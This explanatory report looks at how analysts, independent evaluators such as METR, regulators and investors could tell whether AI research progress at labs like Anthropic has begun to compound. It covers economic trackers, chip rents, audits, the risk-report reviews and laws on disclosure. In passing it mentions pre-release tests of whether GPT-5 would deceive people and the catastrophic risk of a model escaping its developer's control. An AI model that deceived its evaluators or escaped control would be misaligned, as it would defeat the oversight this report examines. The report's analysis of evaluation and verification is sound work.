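The participants' answers about what would change their minds are more useful. Eight mentioned coding ability, often measured by METR's time horizon. One wondered when models would reach 40 hours, which they had roughly done by November 2026. Others suggested a new algorithm discovered by AI, or a tenfold uplift for researchers. All of these would show that AI had become better at research, and a laboratory could observe them all during a single step.

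### Observations that would separate compounding from a step

An observation is useful here only if it would differ depending on whether the speed-up feeds on itself. The table lists some candidates, partly taken from *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post written for a Redwood Research writing programme. The times are rough minimums, based on a first doubling of six months, a six-month research cycle and a new model every three months.

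| Observation | If progress compounds | If it was a step | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times of efficiency, with chips for experiments held constant | Each is shorter than the last | They stay the same or lengthen | 18 months at r = 1.5 |
| Pace after growth in the chip supply stalls | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls | 12 months after the stall |
| Extra research output per index point, for successive models | Stays above the threshold, about 15 percent | Falls below it | 9 months |
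| Results of small experiments when tried at full scale | Mostly hold up | Often fail | 6 months |
| Advances from groups with few chips | Continue | Dry up | 12 to 24 months |

Doubling times are the most direct evidence. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.8, a difference that a 20 percent error could hide. The fourth takes half as long as the first and ends after about 17.5 months in total. In the example of the tool that never improves, progress would already be slowing by then. If r is 1.07, the doubling time takes more than five and a half years to halve, so 18 months of data could rule out a quick takeoff but not a slow one.

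Shorter doubling times are little evidence that the speed-up feeds on itself if the laboratory is also buying chips faster, so the forum post gives much weight to what happens when the chip supply reaches its limits. Two research cycles later, most of the improvements that depended on earlier chip purchases should already have appeared. A company could create the same conditions by holding one research group's computing power fixed for a year.

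Measuring the gain per index point requires at least three successive models, each given to some teams before others. This measure could give the earliest answer. Burtsev also recommends watching whether gains in research ability become more effective at producing further gains. Three models might still be too few to distinguish a takeoff from a growth spurt, so the company would have to keep measuring.

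Small experiments and advances from groups with few chips help show how much computing power limits progress, and so whether r has to exceed 1 or 1.8, but they can't show compounding by themselves. Researchers could test a set of small-scale findings in one large training run within about six months. Advances from universities or from Chinese laboratories short of chips take longer to judge, because people often recognise a breakthrough only in retrospect and a leading company may already have made the same discovery in secret.

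A negative result would also be limited evidence. A reader of the forum post argues that a takeoff may depend on a mental ability that can't be scaled up in people but eventually can be in AI, such as learning from far fewer experiments. Past returns to human research would then reveal little, and one generation of models failing to start a takeoff wouldn't show that later generations would fail too. The post's author replies that the first AI systems to do research will probably work much like people, so low returns now would still make a takeoff less likely. The author expected reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

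## Looking for takeoff in the wider economy

Figures for a country's output, interest rates and electricity use are public, unlike laboratories' internal data, and one company would struggle to distort them. They mainly help test the last of the six claims, that the wider economy has changed pace.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of public AI indicators on June 10, including a tracker of 12 statistics for the American economy. The tracker builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded that an "economic singularity" was not near. He used the term for a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly.

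The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's original page, *Tracking the economic singularity*, called this the "Takeoff Tracker", but the lab soon renamed it the "Transformation Tracker". The new name is less confusing because the lab used "takeoff" to mean explosive economic growth driven by AI, which could come years after AI progress had started to compound. Anyone who quotes the June page as showing "strong evidence" of takeoff should explain that definition.

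Economic growth could accelerate dramatically if AI and robots did all the work. Today a company that buys more machines also needs people to run them, so a shortage of workers limits growth. Without that limit, output would be proportional to capital (machines, buildings and software). Suppose that each year a dollar of capital produces 30 cents of output, people reinvest a quarter of the output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out. The economy then grows 2.5 percent a year (0.25 × 30 − 5). If better technology raises output to 60 cents per dollar of capital, growth rises to 10 percent, and each further improvement raises it again.

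The table gives the lab's readings from the July 1 update in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Indicator | Why it should rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | A shortage of workers no longer limits it | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
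| Growth of output per hour worked | Machines replace labour | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be rich save less | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Less income goes to wages | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Machines make more of the machines | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any sector | Some sector comes to need almost no labour | Neutral |
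| Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | AI needs chips | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D assets | Software matters more | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Intellectual property matters more | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | More machines need more power | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Data centres run on electricity | Mild |

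The supply-chain measures add up capital's share of a product's price across every stage of production. Suppose a phone costs $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 as the return on its capital and spends $50 on parts. The parts supplier pays $10 in wages and keeps $40. Capital has then earned $60 of the $100, so its share along the supply chain is 60 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines with no human labour at any stage. These measures are the closest the tracker comes to measuring physical self-replication, and they show no sign of it. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century.

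The lab left out three of Nordhaus's six indicators. It found two too hard to measure regularly: how easily capital can replace labour, and how much productivity growth the official accounts miss. The third, the ratio of capital to output, could move either way. It might rise while companies build data centres and then fall once each data centre produces much more.

### How the lab grades a reading

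The lab first transforms every indicator that is a share. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so a straight trend line would eventually predict something impossible. The lab therefore uses the logit, or the logarithm of the odds:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

On this scale a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as much as a rise from 90 to about 93 percent, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

It then grades each indicator as follows:

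1. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the fact that a high year tends to follow another high year.
2. It simulates many alternative histories from this model and refits the model to each, to allow for errors in the trend itself.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator only fluctuated around its 2010 level.
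4. It compares a one-year average of the real data with these simulations. A reading in the bottom 20 percent is contradictory evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and anything higher is strong evidence. The rest are neutral.

Step 3 matters most for anyone who wants to quote the results. Suppose a share stood at 30 percent in 2010 and has risen by a third of a percentage point every year since the 1990s. By 2025 it is at 35 percent, but the lab compares it with simulations centred on 30 percent. If the simulations rarely go above 34 percent, the lab will record strong evidence even though the trend has not changed.

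Both "strong" readings seem to reflect trends that began before modern AI, since the lab describes each as a historical upward trend that shows no sign of abating. The lab counts persistent trends on purpose, which is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved towards relying on capital. But a trend that predates modern AI is very weak evidence that AI has recently changed anything.

If the indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three of the 12 to show mild or strong evidence by chance, and about as many to be contradictory. In July six showed mild or strong evidence and none was contradictory, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the six aren't independent. A boom in building data centres would raise spending on computing equipment, electricity generation and probably interest rates, even if the data centres never made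 a profit. Computing equipment's share of business equipment is only back to its level in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, which did not lead to explosive growth.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) that there is no decisive evidence of transformation. In May, it rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. By July, the only change was that the real interest rate had moved from neutral to mild. The lab described the rate in the same words both times, so it may have barely crossed the boundary.

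### Young workers

The same release includes monthly payroll data, which could reveal the effects of AI sooner than output data. The lab followed 25,000 firms and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is much smaller, with annual growth of 1.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

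Economists disagree about what caused the decline in junior hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar age patterns in Denmark, but that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline. Even if AI is the cause, companies may just be adopting existing models, which they could keep doing for years after AI research slowed.

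### Revenue of AI companies

Market data are available sooner than national statistics. In spring 2026 Todd called revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more use out of it. He found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

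The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even if no company grows faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic kept its pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

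Annualising growth over a short period also exaggerates small differences. Todd put Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annualised 81-fold, meaning that revenue tripled in three months (3^4 = 81). *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion a quarter later. That is a 2.8-fold rise, or about 60-fold a year. Todd thought such growth was unlikely to last, because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers.

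By November, growth in AI spending seemed to have slowed sharply, even though use had surged. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the slowdown to lower prices, brought about by cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An economist at Ramp, which handles business expenses, told him that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending growth the most. This counts somewhat against the faster revenue trend.

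Revenue is much weaker evidence about the pace of research. Better algorithms make a given task cheaper, so faster research could lower prices and hold back revenue. Revenue could also grow quickly while research made no progress.

### Rents for computing power

Todd's other market signal is the price of renting chips. If AI could do a person's job, companies would bid for chips until running one more AI worker cost about as much as its work was worth. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour when he wrote and could run around ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is 20 cents an hour for each AI worker, compared with about $50 for an American office worker. The 250-fold gap leaves a lot of room for chip rents to rise as AI approaches human ability.

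Chip rents had historically fallen about 30 percent a year as newer chips arrived, but in the four months before Todd's analysis they rose 30 percent. The usual decline would have lowered them by 11 percent over that period, so they ended up about 46 percent above the old trend. Todd wasn't sure whether the increase was a brief effect of popular new coding tools or the start of a lasting rise.

Faster research could move rents in either direction:

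chips needed = amount of work / work per chip

If better software doubles the work each chip does, and customers respond by wanting three times as much work, they need 1.5 times as many chips and chip rents go up. If they want only 1.5 times as much work, they need a quarter fewer chips and rents go down. So a change in rents can't confirm or refute that research has sped up. Rents also depend on the supply of chips and on how much money investors give AI start-ups to rent them.

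The latest figures on the chip rental market conflict. One index showed the hourly rent of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rising about 40 percent, from $6.38 to $8.92, in the three months to early December, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site CFi.CN. SemiAnalysis recorded a milder rise. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers over the same autumn, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some start-ups rented too many.

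Both could be right. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains that the firm collects market prices automatically and adds surveys of contract prices only for the H100. An owner who leaves B200 servers idle or quietly offers a discount might not affect that index. Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN, so a single company has far more influence over this market than over national output.

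High chip rents can help test whether progress compounds, because they help identify periods when chips are scarce across the industry. Researchers can then check whether laboratories keep accelerating without more chips. Rents can't show whether a particular laboratory is short of chips, because it may own its chips or have rented them years ahead.

### Why the statistics would move late

AI is still a small part of the economy. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. If their revenue quadruples in a year, it adds at most 1 percent to national output. The previous quadrupling, from $25 billion to $100 billion, would have added at most a quarter of a percent, which is too little to distinguish from normal changes in growth. AI also helps its customers produce more, but that takes time because they have to change how they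 work.

Suppose a laboratory releases a model six months after finishing it, and businesses need another year to reorganise around it. The lab at Stanford uses one-year averages, so a sudden change in growth takes six more months to show up at half its size. Together these delays come to two years, not counting the time it takes to publish the figures. In the simple model of compounding with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, software efficiency doubles five times in the first 20 months, a 32-fold gain, and the growth figures could still look normal at the end of that period. Statistical agencies also revise output and productivity figures long after first publishing them, so an early sign of faster growth might disappear.

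Interest rates could move sooner because they depend on what people expect. But investors can't react to an acceleration that a company keeps secret, and they can be wrong about one that it announces. Government borrowing and central banks affect interest rates as well.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately chose slow, direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators" because a real transformation should eventually appear in the slow ones. But its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warns in the research note against relying on lagging indicators. These positions are compatible if people use the tracker to confirm a transformation and other evidence for early warning.

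### What a flat reading rules out

The data from mid-2026 are good evidence that American economic growth had not yet sped up. Phil Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote on the lab's page that there was still little evidence of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data. Altman was wrong to say in July that we were "in the singularity" if he meant it in Nordhaus's sense, which requires growth to have risen.

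But the same readings are compatible with AI progress at Anthropic having doubled its pace, and even having begun to compound. A lab can use its best models for research instead of selling access to them, in which case the wider economy gets almost nothing from them at first. Even a large rise in the output of several thousand researchers is too small to see in national productivity.

Flat productivity growth would become more informative the longer it lasted. If laboratories reported compounding progress for five years and sold the resulting models, but productivity growth did not rise, a delay in economic effects would no longer be a good explanation. Either something outside the laboratories, such as regulation or a shortage of physical equipment, would be limiting growth, or the capability indexes would be measuring gains that had little value in ordinary work.

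## What outsiders can verify

Anyone can download economic statistics or test a released model, but a few companies hold most of the evidence about AI research. An outsider needs a company's records to check that AI writes 90 percent of its code, and access to its newest internal model to check how good that model is.

Chan and colleagues group their 14 indicators by collection method, such as experiments or staff surveys. The table sorts the main indicators by the access an outsider needs to check them.

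| Access needed | Indicator | How an outsider could check it | Main way the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Capability indexes and time horizons of released models | Run the tests again | The developer keeps its best models to itself |
| Public data | Chip sales | Add up the accounts of chip makers and buyers | A laboratory rents chips through other firms |
| Public data | Data centre power | Study satellite images, permits and power contracts | The owner changes what the chips do, which nobody can see from outside |
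| Public data | Economic statistics | Read them | A takeoff inside a few companies doesn't show up for years |
| Company records | Share of code written by AI | Trace a random sample of merged code | The company changes what it counts |
| Company records | Computing power by use | Read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips | Staff label research jobs as something else |
| Company records | Number of researchers | Compare payroll with tax records | The company moves work to contractors |
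| Company records | Capital share of research spending | Audit the accounts | The company reclassifies costs |
| Inside access | Scores and completion dates of unreleased models | Test the models and read the training records | The company withholds a model or supplies a weaker version |
| Inside access | Who proposed and tested each improvement | Read research logs and agents' transcripts | The company chooses which logs to show |
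| Inside access | Uplift | Interview staff whom the evaluator picks | Staff misjudge their own productivity or guard what they say |

Public data can show whether released models are improving faster and whether the pace of economic growth has changed, but much less about how a company does its research. Suppose a data centre supplies 1,000 megawatts to its computers, and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the networking. The site can power about 500,000 chips, but an outsider can't see whether they are running experiments or answering customers' questions.

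Outsiders could verify more with access to company records. An auditor could pick 400 merged lines of code at random and trace each one to a person or an AI system. If AI wrote 90 percent of all the code, the sample would usually give a figure within 3 percentage points of that. The auditor could then confirm how much of the code AI wrote, but not whether that code was useful.

Some records are much harder to distort than others. Payroll figures go to the tax authorities, and employees notice when their pay is wrong. Nobody else relies on a company's figure for AI-written code, so the company can change the definition without inconveniencing anybody. I would therefore find a claim more convincing if it agreed with the payroll and the electricity bill than if it relied on the code figure alone.

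An evaluator with inside access who tests five unreleased models can't tell from the tests whether a sixth exists. Computing records offer a partial check. If known training runs, experiments and customer use account for 93 percent of the chips' working time, the evaluator can ask what the other 7 percent was used for. A large hidden training run would be hard to fit into a small remainder.

### METR's review of the February risk report

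In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

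The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 45 percent or 1 percent. METR considered this a significant flaw because a 45 percent chance would be far too high to call the risk very low.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify their answers, and four ended up below 50 percent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

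Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey may also have influenced employees' answers, since it opened by telling them that their answers were a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. METR's own trial had also shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work.

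The most important objection for a claim about takeoff is that Anthropic considered only full automation. METR thought progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. The survey question would have missed this case.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it automating a field of research. A model that only the developer's staff can use has no record of public use, so a claim about it needs better internal evidence.

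For later surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which could give earlier warning than employees' opinions.

METR started its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic the final drafts on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous.

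### The access agreements of autumn 2026

Outside evaluators have gained more access. For a pilot review in 2025, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools.

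METR will publish its own results, and Anthropic has given up its veto, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require redactions. In its November assessments, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR can therefore tell readers when evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence for themselves.

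OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of how long the model could work autonomously and whether it would deceive people, among other things. These tests covered one model before release and gave little insight into how the company did its research.

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for a claim about the pace of progress than for most findings, because the figures go out of date within months.

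The four assessors may each examine a different question rather than give independent opinions on the same one. If only one looks at research automation, nobody else checks its reading of the evidence. METR works at both companies, so it is well placed to notice whether they measure things differently, but confidentiality could prevent it from publishing the comparison.

### Who pays the evaluators

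Anthropic's standard says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work. Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need money from AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

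Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3 percent of the firm's revenue over those five years. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, might depend much more on the money. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

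Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people.

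Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. METR's main power is to publish. That may be enough for judging a claim of takeoff, since the public needs the evidence, but it wouldn't be enough to stop a company from doing something dangerous.

Staffing is also a serious limit. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff to work with several companies and do its own research. The effect of social ties is harder to assess. They might bias METR in Anthropic's favour, but people in the same circle may also share an expectation that a takeoff is coming and read ambiguous evidence as a sign of it.

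Many of the outside analyses also come from METR. Its technical staff include Tom Cunningham, Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Megan Kinniment, whose work covers the economics of self-improvement, pretraining loss and time horizons. If METR's assessment of a laboratory agrees with these analyses, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate organisations.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. She thinks evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult questions. These scientists could also tell which evaluators were too friendly to the companies.

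Even METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, though it did publish an appendix on its methods. When evidence is redacted, a second organisation could examine the same material and publish its own estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, readers would learn how much the estimates depended on judgment.

Adding evaluators would also give more people access to secrets. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could still cite such incidents, in some cases rightly, as a reason to restrict access.

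### What state and European laws require

Embedded evaluators need a company's consent, but some disclosure is compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has the most direct rule on internal use. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

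The Act leaves several gaps for anyone trying to judge a claim of takeoff:

- The summaries concern catastrophic risk, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A developer doesn't have to report how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving.
- The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may know something that the public doesn't.
- A model counts as a frontier model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the reporting duty doesn't cover them, however much research they do.

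Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the valuation Anthropic sought in its share offering. Bad publicity would probably cost a company more than the fine.

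New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Faster research is not in itself a safety incident, so the deadline wouldn't apply to the start of a takeoff unless such an incident also occurred.

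The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider.

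Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers are closer to a supervisor's than any METR has. But the duties mostly apply to models that a developer places on the European market. The AI Act's recitals exempt a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others. A developer could argue that a model used only for research fits this description, and the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the next product. The outcome would determine whether European officials could examine the models most relevant to a takeoff.

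### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share offering in late October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that the filing showed how the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The figures in the filing, including AI's share of the code, are therefore more credible than they would be in a blog post.

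A company's published figures can be accurate but uninformative. For example, readers may mistake a rise in code per engineer for a gain in productivity, even if the count is correct. The company's financial auditor doesn't vouch for such figures, because its opinion covers only the financial statements. Guidance that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in 2020 asks companies to define their performance measures and disclose important changes in how they calculate them. If Anthropic made these disclosures for its code count, they could help explain the jump from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level.

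Warnings in a filing should be read differently from figures. Companies list everything that might go wrong because investors can sue over a risk the company knew about and left out. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold could reflect a real expectation, a lawyer's caution, or both.

Securities law also does little to stop a laboratory from keeping an acceleration in its research private for some time by staying silent. A listed company must disclose certain things and not mislead investors, but it has no general duty to announce every important development at once.

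### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person able to contradict a company's account. California's Act protects employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

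These protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team isn't in that group, but may know the most about the pace of progress. California's other protections mainly cover reports that an employer has broken the law, but speeding up AI research is legal.

An employee who thinks the company has misled investors has a clearer way to report it. Employers can't use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, and a successful tip can earn 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. An engineer therefore has more legal support for exposing exaggerated progress than undisclosed progress.

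Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would cover employees and contractors more broadly. It would protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety even if no specific law forbids the conduct.

### Bills in Congress

Three larger proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A rule that applies only at release would miss a takeoff driven by models a company keeps for its own research.

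The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most for verification because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with legal authority that METR lacks. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and to enforce that limit it would have to decide how to measure their growth.

The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a weaker bill of its own that would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field, but would leave companies more freedom to choose a lenient one.

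Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

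## A worked case: Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended the filing for its share offering to say that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. Three months earlier, it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR spent most of those three months examining the company's data, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most of what happens inside an AI laboratory.

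### The August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

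METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because readers of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3, whereas knowing about the 1.97 would have led them to expect Anthropic to reach its threshold soon. In Anthropic's defence, the 1.97 came from a single indicator.

In its review of the risk report, METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had written something close to this in private, so the two organisations disagreed more about what to tell the public than about the facts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the company several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, could have asked for an outside review of the report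 but had not.

The company had at least begun to estimate the right thing, after METR (2026) had criticised its February report for considering only full automation.

Anthropic's August estimate and the figure METR published in November measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with how fast the same research would go without AI, while METR compared the improvement of Anthropic's models with their improvement in an earlier period. The change from "less than 2" in August to "about 2" in November is therefore no evidence that anything sped up between those months.

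### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its larger report from November 5, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

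Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR called this access unprecedented. But as Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely heavily on data Anthropic produced.

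Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check was not needed to estimate how fast the models improved, but it might have helped with the harder question of why they improved at that rate, because it could have shown how many chips went into capabilities research.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. This seems a fairly minor problem, because METR disclosed it and it affected only one of several team members. METR's remark that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions is more worrying, because that risk applies to everyone on the team and to every later assessment.

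### What METR estimated

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment, according to Brinsa. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

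| Calculation | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A value of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in a year as they used to gain in 23 months, while 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The confidence interval assumes that METR's main method is right, so the range of results under other choices of method better shows how uncertain the 1.9 is.

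In April, Anthropic had found nearly the same ratio, 1.86, but from less than five months of data that depended heavily on Mythos Preview. METR had about a year of data, including several newer models. In the spring, Todd had thought a lucky result for one model was one of the likelier explanations, but METR's data make that much less plausible.

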